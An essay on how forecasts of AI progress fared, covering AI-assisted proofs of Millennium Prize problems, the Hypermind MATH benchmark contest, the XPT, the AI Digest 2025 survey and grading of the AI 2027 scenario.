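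Those rumours had a basis. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on closely related problems for almost a year with the help of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. They had a breakthrough on 15 August. Buckmaster complained that OpenAI had started only after hearing about their work, and that it had not answered when he asked whether its model had been trained on their drafts. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the drafts before publication, though it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's sessions had helped improve its models. Regardless of this dispute, anyone who had followed the pair's progress would have been less surprised in September than the public was.

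### What the LEAP panel had expected

A year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked forecasters how likely such an event was, as part of its regular survey of specialists and superforecasters, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, it asked 277 experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The median answers in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and members of the public gave similar numbers.

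The forecasts varied widely around the medians. A quarter of the experts gave at least 50% by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Many of those with high forecasts cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, which later turned out to be Navier–Stokes, perhaps within a year and a half. Those with low forecasts mostly ignored or dismissed the remark. One of them cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about any of the problems. Hassabis's date was off by about two months, although a rival company produced the proof.

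Other forecasts were low because only one of the seven Millennium problems had been solved in 25 years. Some respondents said that the problems needed deep new concepts, or that AI would need an entirely new architecture. One mathematician objected that Olympiad problems can be solved with known techniques in an afternoon, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. This was a fair comparison of their difficulty, but it turned out to be a poor guide to how long AI would take to progress from one to the other.

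The 2027 question will resolve as "no", so the 10% forecast shouldn't be scored at 3.3 bits of surprise. In FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland explains that "solved" meant solved according to the Clay Institute, which waits at least two years after publication. A proof from September 2026 therefore can't qualify before September 2028. Mayland had noticed this and gave 2% for 2027. He gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median.

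The panel will therefore get credit for a low 2027 forecast even though AI moved faster than most of its members seem to have expected. It is hard to say how much faster. A forecaster who applied the rule strictly should have been close to zero for 2027, so a median of 10% suggests that many were estimating whether AI would find a proof by then, rather than whether the institute would have accepted one. The rule affects the 2030 forecast less. If the institute accepts the proof by then, the median expert will have been surprised by 2.3 bits.

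### The Riemann hypothesis, 20 November 2026

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that all the zeros of the zeta function, a function of complex numbers, lie on a single line, apart from a well-understood set. The positions of the zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives an equivalent version based on a random model, in which each whole number x is prime with probability 1/ln(x), independently of the others. The hypothesis states that the true count of primes up to n is within about the square root of n of the count this model predicts, give or take logarithmic factors.

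As late as the summer of 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that neither humans nor AI had made progress on the Riemann hypothesis. On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results at once. One showed that the zeros lie at most 3/8 away from the critical line, which Aaronson thought already gave most of the consequences that a full proof would have for number theory. On 20 November, Alpöge announced a full proof, which he had found with an unreleased version of Claude.

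According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof was about 17 million lines of Lean code, probably more than people had ever written in the language. Written out as text, the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages. The next day, members of the Lean community used several independent checkers to confirm that the code proves the hypothesis. Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, points out that the checks show the proof is correct but don't explain it, and mathematicians expect to need months or years to understand the ideas.

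The work was also more collaborative than the Navier–Stokes proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Alpöge says he chose the direction himself. He combined two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and found the right analogue of that setting for the real problem. From there, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him. His timeline runs from one of OpenAI's results of 6 October to 16 November, so the final approach took about six weeks.

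### Where the date 2035 came from

Soon after the announcement, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an advocate of AI safety, wrote that one week earlier forecasters had still expected the Riemann hypothesis to be resolved in 2035. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) identifies the source as a question on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, about when a person or a machine will resolve the hypothesis. It is easy to confuse with another Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which also had a median in 2035 but asks when an AI system will solve any Millennium problem on its own and have the proof published in a journal.

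The 2035 figure was somewhat out of date. Mowshowitz notes that many Metaculus users do not keep their forecasts current, so they probably expected an earlier date, though still one well after 2026. The median had been in the 2040s as recently as July, so forecasts were getting earlier, but more slowly than the mathematics was advancing. Tao, asked about a month before the proof, had suggested 2050.

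Not every forecast underestimated the pace of progress. The table gives the main forecasts made before the two proofs, including four from the page of the Metaculus question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) and one from Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*.

| Date of forecast | Forecasters | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
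| By January 2025 | 182 Metaculus users | Anyone solves another Millennium problem before 2028 | 58% |
| August–September 2025 | 277 LEAP experts | AI solves or substantially helps to solve one | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| November 2025 | 61 Metaculus users | Anyone solves the next one | Median September 2031 |
| November 2025 | 230 Metaculus users | AI solves the next one | 38% |
| November 2025 | 21 Metaculus users | Anyone solves the Riemann hypothesis | Median December 2059 |
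| November 2025 | 20 Metaculus users | AI solves one independently, with journal publication | Median June 2035 |
| November 2026 | Metaculus users | Anyone resolves the Riemann hypothesis | Median 2035 |

The 58% forecast was good. The groups that gave the latest dates were also small, and a median from about 20 volunteers is weak evidence of what experts in general believed.

The closest estimate of how likely forecasters thought a proof was in 2026 comes from a later LEAP survey, since a median date doesn't give that probability. Williams reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. The Riemann proof therefore carried at least 3.3 bits of surprise for them, and more if they thought another of the remaining problems was more likely to be solved first.

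The most confident forecast on record came from a Claude model, which gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window, so the proof carried about 11 bits of surprise. By the model's own later analysis, its biggest mistake was failing to consider why someone would be asking. Within days of the proof, a betting market's odds that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to above 50%. P versus NP, another Millennium problem, asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mowshowitz thought that 5% had been too low and that the jump was an overreaction.

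### What these tasks have in common

In all of these cases, a program can check whether the system has succeeded. It can compare a number with the known answer to an AIME or FrontierMath problem, compare a grid with the solution to an ARC puzzle, or run a proof through Lean. Attempts cost little compared with physical experiments, and failed ones do no harm. These conditions provide plenty of feedback for reinforcement learning and make thousands of attempts at a problem more useful than one.

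The checks have also become stricter. A model could get a FrontierMath answer right by using a conjecture it had not proved, and the mathematicians who read o3-mini's reasoning found that it had done this. Lean rejects an argument with a gap. In early 2025 it was reasonable to doubt whether models were doing mathematics or only calculating well, but that doubt doesn't apply to the proofs of 2026.

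People still disagree about what such a surprise is evidence of. One response to the Riemann proof was that the problem must have been easier than everyone thought, in which case people had misjudged the problem rather than AI. Häggström quotes a reply from Nate Soares, another advocate of AI safety, who granted the point but added that much more efficient AI algorithms may then also be easier to find than expected. The reply shows that the first response is not very reassuring, but it doesn't show that AI research resembles number theory. One difference is that Lean, which checks mathematical proofs, can't check whether a proposed training method works.

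Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything that can be definitively tested, including improving AI. Williams instead considers the possibility that the ability doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, which might leave us with systems that solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Despite this difference, both expect the fastest progress where success is easy to check.

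Some dangerous abilities meet that condition. For example, an attempt to break into a computer either gets the protected file or doesn't. Häggström lists cybersecurity alongside software engineering as a field where AI advanced enormously over the same twelve months. Alignment mostly doesn't meet the condition, because there is no answer key for behaviour in untested conditions. The method that produced these surprises therefore can't be applied to alignment in the same way.

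## The forecasts for the MATH benchmark

The best-documented capability surprise is modest compared with the proofs of 2026. It occurred on MATH, a benchmark of contest problems for American secondary-school students, nearly all of which current models solve. In 2021 the best model solved 6.9%. Paid forecasters expected the best score to be about 13% by the end of June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. They had recorded probability distributions for this and three other benchmarks almost a year ahead, so the size of the surprise doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

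### A test that looked out of reach

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from competitions such as the AIME, with 5,000 of them set aside for testing. The problems cover seven subjects at five levels of difficulty, and each has one final answer that a program can compare with a key. In one problem, Tom has a red marble, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones, and the solver must count the different pairs he can choose. He can choose one pair of yellows or six pairs of different colours, so the answer is 7. The arithmetic is easy, but the solver has to notice that the yellow marbles are interchangeable.

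The record of 6.9% belonged to the largest GPT-2 model, which had extra training on mathematics exercises. The much larger GPT-3 scored 5.2% with examples in its prompt. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that if the trend with size continued, a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40%, and they concluded that large gains would need new algorithms. The scores of the GPT-2 models give the same parameter count. Going from 0.1 billion to 1.5 billion parameters raised the score from 5.4% to 6.9%, or about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, the remaining 33 points would take about 26 more tenfold increases from roughly 10^9 parameters. The estimate therefore extended a trend across 26 orders of magnitude from data that covered little more than one.

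"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" also reported that models scored lower when they wrote out a solution before giving the answer. A reader in 2021 would have had little reason to expect much from the step-by-step reasoning that models relied on a year later.

For comparison, six university students each had an hour to solve 20 of the problems by hand. One who disliked mathematics got 8 right, or 40%. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 right and missed the other two because of arithmetic mistakes. Six people and 20 problems allow only a rough comparison, but most adults would probably get fewer than half right.

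### The Hypermind contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who helped create MATH, commissioned the forecasts in 2021 from Hypermind, a platform where people forecast for money. Four questions covered the best score on a benchmark as of 30 June each year from 2022 to 2025, and two covered computing power. The prizes totaled $30,000 over the four years, and between 60 and 70 people took part.

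Each forecaster entered a probability distribution for each date. The interface gave them little control over the distribution's shape, and on some questions it limited the width. Someone who thought 12% was likely but 50% was possible could not easily express both beliefs. Forecasters also discussed little on the site, partly because they were competing for a fixed pot of money and gained nothing by explaining their reasoning to rivals.

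The crowd's median forecasts for MATH were 12.7% for 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. These looked too high to Steinhardt. In *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting* (2021), a post on his blog Bounded Regret, he wrote that he wasn't sure his own range for 2025 would have reached 50%. He assumed that the forecasters were right and he was wrong, but he was curious how they had got their numbers. Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a good record who entered the contest, was also sceptical of the crowd's 2025 forecast. He thought Steinhardt deferred to it too readily, since anybody could enter the contest.

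### How Minerva reached 50%

On 30 June 2022, the day the first forecasts came due, Google researchers published a model called Minerva. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, trained Google's existing general language model, PaLM, on a further 38.5 billion tokens of scientific papers and mathematical web pages. Programs that gather web text often strip out formulas, so the team wrote theirs to keep them.

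The test prompt included four worked examples, and the model wrote out its reasoning before each answer. The model also made many attempts at each problem, with the final answer chosen by vote, the method OpenAI later used with o1 on the AIME. The table shows how much the extra training and the vote each added to the score.

| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one attempt | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
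| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The smallest Minerva, with voting, scored almost three times as high as a PaLM model more than 60 times its size. The mid-sized Minerva passed 40% with about 24 orders of magnitude fewer parameters than the 2021 extrapolation required. That extrapolation assumed that developers would change little except model size, but Google also changed the training text, the prompt and the method for choosing an answer.

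Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested davinci-002, then OpenAI's latest public model, which scored 19.1%. The forecasters had treated 6.9% as the state of the art, but by mid-2022 a public model could already beat their median forecast. Nobody had published a score for it under the same conditions, so part of the surprise came from people having tried so little on the benchmark.

If Google had published Minerva a day later, the official result for 2022 would have been 6.9%, and the crowd would have looked too optimistic. The score on a single date is a noisy measure when one paper can raise it by 43 points. A straight line between the crowd's medians for 2024 and 2025 reaches Minerva's score of 50.3% at about the end of May 2025. By that measure Minerva was almost three years early, and a day's delay would not have changed that.

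### The other three benchmarks

MMLU, the other well-known benchmark in the contest, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, taken from school, university and professional exams. Guessing would score about 25%, and GPT-3 had scored 44%. The video benchmark, Something Something v2, tests whether a system can recognise what is happening in short clips. The last forecasting question was about robustness, meaning how often a system still labels small photographs correctly after someone has slightly altered them to fool it.

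| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10, altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals. Planned Obsolescence reports that the forecasters had thought any MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. Well-calibrated forecasters would miss two or more of four unrelated questions about 5% of the time. These two questions were related, since both depended on language models, so the two misses are weaker evidence of poor calibration than the 5% figure suggests. But their being related is a poor excuse for the MATH forecast, because the result was far outside the interval.

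Steinhardt was somewhat worried that the robustness benchmark, the only one of the four with a clear connection to safety, was also the only one to fall short of its forecast. If abilities arrive early and safety methods arrive late, developers have less time than either forecast alone would suggest. This result is weak evidence of this pattern, because it comes from one benchmark in one year, and the miss was under 4 points and within the forecasters' expected range.

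### Were the forecasters just bad at this?

Steinhardt considered whether progress had been ordinary and the forecasters had done badly. The prizes were small, and he calculated that each participant could expect about $20 per benchmark per year. The figure for 2022 was probably lower, since only $3,000 of the prize money was for that year. If that money was split equally among the six questions, each participant could expect less than $8 for forecasting MATH. The interface may also have made the forecasters' intervals too narrow, and those used to forecasting geopolitics may have known little about machine learning.

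His best reply was a second forecast. He had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and a particular interest in AI, to predict the MATH score in 2026. They used different software that allowed a distribution of any shape. The 2022 score of 50.3% was already around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026. Low pay, a bad interface and lack of interest can't explain that miss, although it was much milder than Hypermind's.

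Lifland's estimates help separate the effect of the interface from the effect of judgement. He had complained at the time that the interface forced him to make all his forecasts too narrow. Looking back, he thought there was a 90% chance that the MATH result would have been above his 95th percentile even if he could have drawn any curve. For MMLU, he gave a 40% chance that a better interface would have brought the result inside his 90% interval. These are hindsight estimates of what he would have done, but they were unflattering to him. The limits on width may well have turned a moderate miss on MMLU into a bad one, but they did much less to cause the miss on MATH.

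Steinhardt later conceded part of the criticism, writing that the Hypermind forecasters did not seem especially good at AI questions, or else had not tried hard enough. Planned Obsolescence had called them superforecasters, which one commenter thought unfair because the pay and the software were so poor. The contest is therefore weak evidence of how superforecasters in general would have done. But Steinhardt and Lifland, who knew the field, had both expected less progress than the crowd did, so better-informed forecasters would not necessarily have done better.

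Another objection was that people had misjudged the benchmark. A commenter who had bet against fast AI progress, with MATH among the conditions, downloaded the problems after Minerva's result and found that many needed only routine calculation. The earlier record also came from a small, old model. The commenter concluded that MATH was surprisingly easy, rather than that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics. The other bettor replied that existing models must then have had much of the ability when they made the bet, which was also a reason to expect faster progress. The score of 19.1% for davinci-002 gives both of them some support. But the forecasters could have read the problems, which had been public since 2021. If MATH was easy, they failed to see it in time, which is the same kind of mistake as failing to see that a dangerous ability is within easy reach.

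The result changed people's broader views by different amounts. Lifland wrote in *Personal forecasting retrospective* that he had moved his median date for advanced AI earlier, to 2050, partly because of MATH. The commenter with the bet now gave the bet about a 50% chance of being won by 2026, but had moved their overall date only a few years earlier.

### The second round

In July 2022 Steinhardt spent an hour with his research group forecasting the scores for June 2023. He recorded the forecasts and the reasoning behind them in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*.

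He first looked at the trend on MATH. The score had risen by about 2.9 points a month since the benchmark appeared, and the same pace for another year would have brought it to 85%. But on most benchmarks, progress had slowed after the first big gain. He guessed that progress on MATH would be 60% as fast, which gave a forecast of 71%.

He then listed ways to improve on Minerva. The most promising was a better way to choose among its attempts. When the middle-sized model made 256 attempts at each problem, at least one was correct, with sound reasoning, on at least 68% of problems, but voting among the attempts gave the right answer on only 43%. More training data, better prompts and a better-trained base model might each add a few points. He thought a total gain of 21 points was fairly plausible if a large company tried, which again gave 71%. He also saw a 12% chance that nobody would make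 significant progress. After seeing that the median forecast on Metaculus was 74%, he settled on 73%, with a 10th percentile of 55% and a 90th percentile of 90%.

For MMLU, his median was 82%. Hypermind's was 72.5%, which he thought was too low. DeepMind's Chinchilla held the record, but Minerva did better on the science and mathematics subjects, which made up a third of the total. Combining Minerva's score on those with Chinchilla's on the rest would already give about 74%, more than the crowd's median for the following summer.

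In June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, these were at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's distributions, and his medians were off by about 3 and 4 points. He judged that Metaculus had done slightly better than he had and Hypermind much worse. He rated Hypermind's MATH forecast above his own because it was narrower and still contained the result. But GPT-4's MMLU score was far outside Hypermind's distribution, about 14 points above its July median. This was a larger miss than the first one on MMLU, which was 10 points and should have served as a warning.

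A participant suggested that the site's traders knew less about AI, and that a display of current scores drew uninformed people towards low forecasts. The same person had not taken part in the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's result for months before the public did. A few people therefore already know some of the results that surprise outside forecasters, but aren't free to share them.

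Steinhardt also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. OpenAI researchers had set the MATH record by fine-tuning GPT-4. He attributed about 8 points of its gain over Minerva to training on step-by-step solutions that had reached the right answer, 5 to its size, 4 to a better balance between size and data, and 2 to more data. He estimated that it lost about 1 point because it had seen less mathematical text in fine-tuning. He had anticipated most of these factors, but forgot that new models would have more training data and that a new model could be worse than Minerva in some respects.

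He was right that a better way of choosing among attempts would help. The same researchers found one that raised the score by about 10%, but it didn't count because they trained it on data the contest's rules excluded. With it, the result would have been above his median instead of below.

### What the forecasters learned

Steinhardt's forecasts improved greatly between the two rounds, but two good results are a small sample. A cruder method would have done even better on MATH. Averaging the scores expected from no progress (50%) and from progress at the old pace (85%) would have given a forecast of about 68%, which was off by less than 2 points.

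The second round was also easier. In 2021, forecasters had to guess when somebody would find a method that worked. By July 2022 they had one, so they could study its mistakes and estimate how much fixing each one would raise the score. A bolder forecast alone would have helped Steinhardt less. If he had concluded from Minerva only that AI moves fast, he might have extrapolated the earlier pace and predicted 85%, which was 15 points too high.

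Metaculus users slightly overestimated the 2023 result. Their forecasts rose during the year, and Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* shows a final median of 76.3% for June 2023, with the middle half of the distribution running from 70.7% to 79.5%. The result of 69.6% was a mild downward surprise, just below that range. Metaculus users were still much closer than the crowd of 2021, whose forecast for 2023 was almost 49 points too low.

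Forecasters also seem to do better when they write numbers down. In 2022, Steinhardt thought, based on hallway conversations, that AI researchers were worse than generalists at predicting these benchmarks. A year later, after seeing formal forecasts from both groups, including those in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, he thought the experts had done better. Experts who register forecasts may be better than the average researcher, but he suspected that the extra effort of making a formal forecast also helped.

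Scores on MATH continued to rise, and people disagreed about whether models should be allowed to use tools. The best score at the end of 2023 was 84.3%, according to *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025), and came from a version of GPT-4 that could run programs. One of the people who had collected the human scores objected that the students had worked without calculators, and that a short program can solve many AIME problems by trying a thousand possible answers. Others thought tools should be allowed, since nobody will stop future systems from using them. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, had asked Metaculus users to predict the best result before 2025. The correct answer turned out to be 94.8%, the score OpenAI had published for o1. In 2021 the Hypermind crowd had expected 52% by June 2025, with a range of roughly 40% to 60%.

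People could correct their forecasts for MATH because they faced the same question every year and learned from each result. Forecasters of a dangerous ability that no system has yet can't do this. Like the forecasters of 2021, they have few serious attempts to learn from. One reader of the 2022 results suggested looking at how scores on other benchmarks had changed soon after release. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Given that precedent and how few attempts had been made on MATH, the reader thought even a score of 80% should have had more than a 5% chance, but admitted to having worked this out only after Minerva.

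## Forecasting tournaments and yearly predictions, 2022 to 2026

The Hypermind contest had only four benchmark questions, and people mostly remember the one that forecasters got badly wrong. Larger exercises give a fairer sample because their organisers fix a long list of questions in advance and later score them all, including those with unsurprising results. The main exercises of 2022 to 2026 also included people with very different expectations of AI, so we can compare how surprised each group was.

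### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran for four months in 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part, and they stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The organisers encouraged them to forecast accurately and to write explanations that helped others do the same. Hypermind's forecasters had gained nothing by explaining their forecasts, so the XPT was a better test of what careful people could work out together.

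The 172 questions covered topics from pandemics to nuclear weapons, and 38 had known answers when the Forecasting Research Institute scored the first batch. The table shows the probability each of the two groups had given to four AI results, and the corresponding surprise in bits. QuALITY is a benchmark of questions about long passages of text.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
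| Score on MATH | 21.4% (2.2 bits) | 9.3% (3.4 bits) |
| Score on MMLU | 25.0% (2.0 bits) | 7.2% (3.8 bits) |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% (1.2 bits) | 20.1% (2.3 bits) |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% (3.5 bits) | 2.3% (5.4 bits) |
| Total | 9.0 bits | 15.0 bits |

The experts may have been unlucky. If each percentage is the chance of a result at least as good as the real one, a well-calibrated group would collect 9 bits or more on four unrelated questions about 13% of the time, and 15 bits or more less than 1% of the time. These questions were related, so both totals are weaker evidence of miscalibration, but bad luck is still a poor explanation for the superforecasters' total.

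The Olympiad gold was the biggest surprise for both groups. In July 2025, AI systems earned gold without solving the last of the contest's six problems, which is usually the hardest. At the 2026 Olympiad in Shanghai, several systems got full marks.

Superforecasters expected too much change in climate technology, so they do not always expect too little. Their median forecast for the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram, but it actually cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines removed about 10,000. Domain experts were even further off, with forecasts of $3.50 and 600,000 tonnes.

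In both fields, the specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

Individual participants in both groups failed to beat two rules that require no expertise, predicting no change and continuing the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the medians still did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted the Olympiad gold.

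More XPT questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%.

### Open Philanthropy's questions on Metaculus

In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned Metaculus to run a forecasting tournament on AI progress, with prize money. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers, and Prieto (2023) checked whether the forecasts tended to err in one direction in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*.

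He looked at where each outcome fell in the crowd's final distribution. If forecasts are unbiased, the outcomes' percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 100. They did over all 69 questions, but this was because errors on different types of questions cancelled out. Benchmark scores tended to land high in the distributions, so forecasters had underestimated them. Computing power and the number of research papers tended to land low. Economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, also landed slightly low, but by an amount that chance could explain.

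Prieto had doubts about one possible reading of this, that AI does surprisingly well on tests while everything else lags behind. Some of the computing power questions were about a list of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and sometimes lack the chips that AI developers use. The number of papers that appear in a six-month period may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. Most of the forecasts also resolved before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. So the benchmark result is relevant to AI capabilities, but the downward surprises may be weak evidence about them.

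The overestimates were often large. When an outcome fell below a forecast's median, it was more likely to be below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, outcomes would have fallen between the 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as below the 10th.

The forecasts were also not very informative. Metaculus uses a version of the log score in which higher is better and spreading probability evenly over the whole range scores zero. The crowd averaged 0.70 on these questions, compared with 2.17 on all the site's numerical questions. About 70% of its forecasts did better than an even spread. Prieto found no strong evidence that the crowd did worse on questions about two years ahead than on those under a year, so the longer time horizon alone does not explain the poor scores.

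### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The next group expected far more from AI. AI Digest recruited 421 people, mainly through its AI newsletter and X, to forecast what would happen in 2025. Epoch AI describes them as fairly junior. About three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

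The starting scores in the table include o3's, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open. The last column shows how many of the respondents' 80% intervals contained the outcome. Only 111 to 149 people gave a valid interval for each question.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
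| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73.0% |

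On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the code that each model starts with, and a score of 1 matches a human expert. The respondents correctly expected AI to go from well below the experts to slightly above them in a year. Their intervals on the benchmarks were about the right width, a big improvement on the Hypermind crowd's intervals.

The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks, because two opposite errors partly cancelled. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual score before o3 and about 10% too high afterwards. The person who analysed the survey for Epoch AI also overestimated the score, writing in May 2025 that it would clearly pass 50% by the end of the year.

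Cybench was the worst miss among the benchmarks. Some respondents gave general reasons why the tasks were hard instead of extending the existing trend. Many also overestimated companies' reluctance to report high hacking scores, which they thought would attract scrutiny, so part of their error was about what companies would publish rather than what models could do. The OSWorld miss is harder to interpret because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July, so the scores at the beginning and end of the year came from different tests.

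Respondents' forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. Some argued that companies were working specifically on this benchmark, and others that scores usually climb quickly once they pass the halfway mark. Both arguments were reasonable, but the models Epoch AI had tested had together solved only 87% of the problems, so the median forecast required a single model to beat all of them combined.

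#### Danger levels, revenue and public concern

The survey also covered dangerous abilities more directly than most forecasting exercises. OpenAI rates its models' risk as low, medium, high or critical in several areas, and respondents estimated the chance that each rating would rise during 2025. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for autonomy, and both ratings rose from low to medium. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the median chance of a rise from medium to high was 30%. That rating also rose, which was a surprise of 1.7 bits.

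Many respondents had argued that models would struggle to devise truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But a model could also reach the high level by giving meaningful help to someone with basic training in biology, and the respondents had underestimated how soon that would happen. This is only one question, and the rating is OpenAI's own judgement. Still, it is an upward surprise about a danger. The argument for early alignment work depends on surprises of this kind, and benchmark scores cannot provide them.

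Revenue was the most striking miss. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The respondents were more optimistic about AI than nearly anyone else, yet many expected revenue only to double or triple. It grew almost fivefold, to $30.4 billion. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

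The forecasters overestimated how much AI would concern the public. Some had expected job losses and safety worries to make it a major political issue, but by the end of the year, the share of Americans who named technology as the country's biggest problem had risen by only about 0.2 percentage points.

### Grading AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) expected even faster progress. Their scenario, *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, has AI automating AI research and then becoming superintelligent during 2027. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later, so by their own estimates progress was more likely than not to be slower than in the scenario.

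In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. The team estimated how fast each quantity was changing relative to the scenario. For example, if a score rises by 10 points in six months in the scenario but takes a year to do so in reality, the pace is 50%. The overall pace was about 65%.

That number depends on how the team combined the predictions. Averaging all 15 individually gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The team preferred to average by category, because seven of the 15 concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. The paces also varied widely. In the scenario, the best SWE-bench Verified score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. The 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace predicted by the team's model, but at only 66% of the pace on the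 graph they had published, which contained an error.

The newsletter Second Thoughts made a sharper criticism, pointing out that uplift, or how much AI speeds up the development of AI software, was at only 17% of the predicted level, and that the 65% mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centres. This is a serious objection because the whole second half of the scenario depends on uplift. The 17% figure was low partly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. Someone from the project noted in reply that revenue had since overtaken the scenario's prediction.

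By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Part of the rise may come from their dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions from the sample, including the disappointing one for SWE-bench. As in the AI Digest survey, their biggest error was about how much the public would care about AI. The update also counts the scenario's account of China in mid-2026 as more of a miss, because the team had seen no sign of the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects or making computing power a high priority.

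As results came in, AI Futures Project moved its expected dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. By August his median was November 2027.

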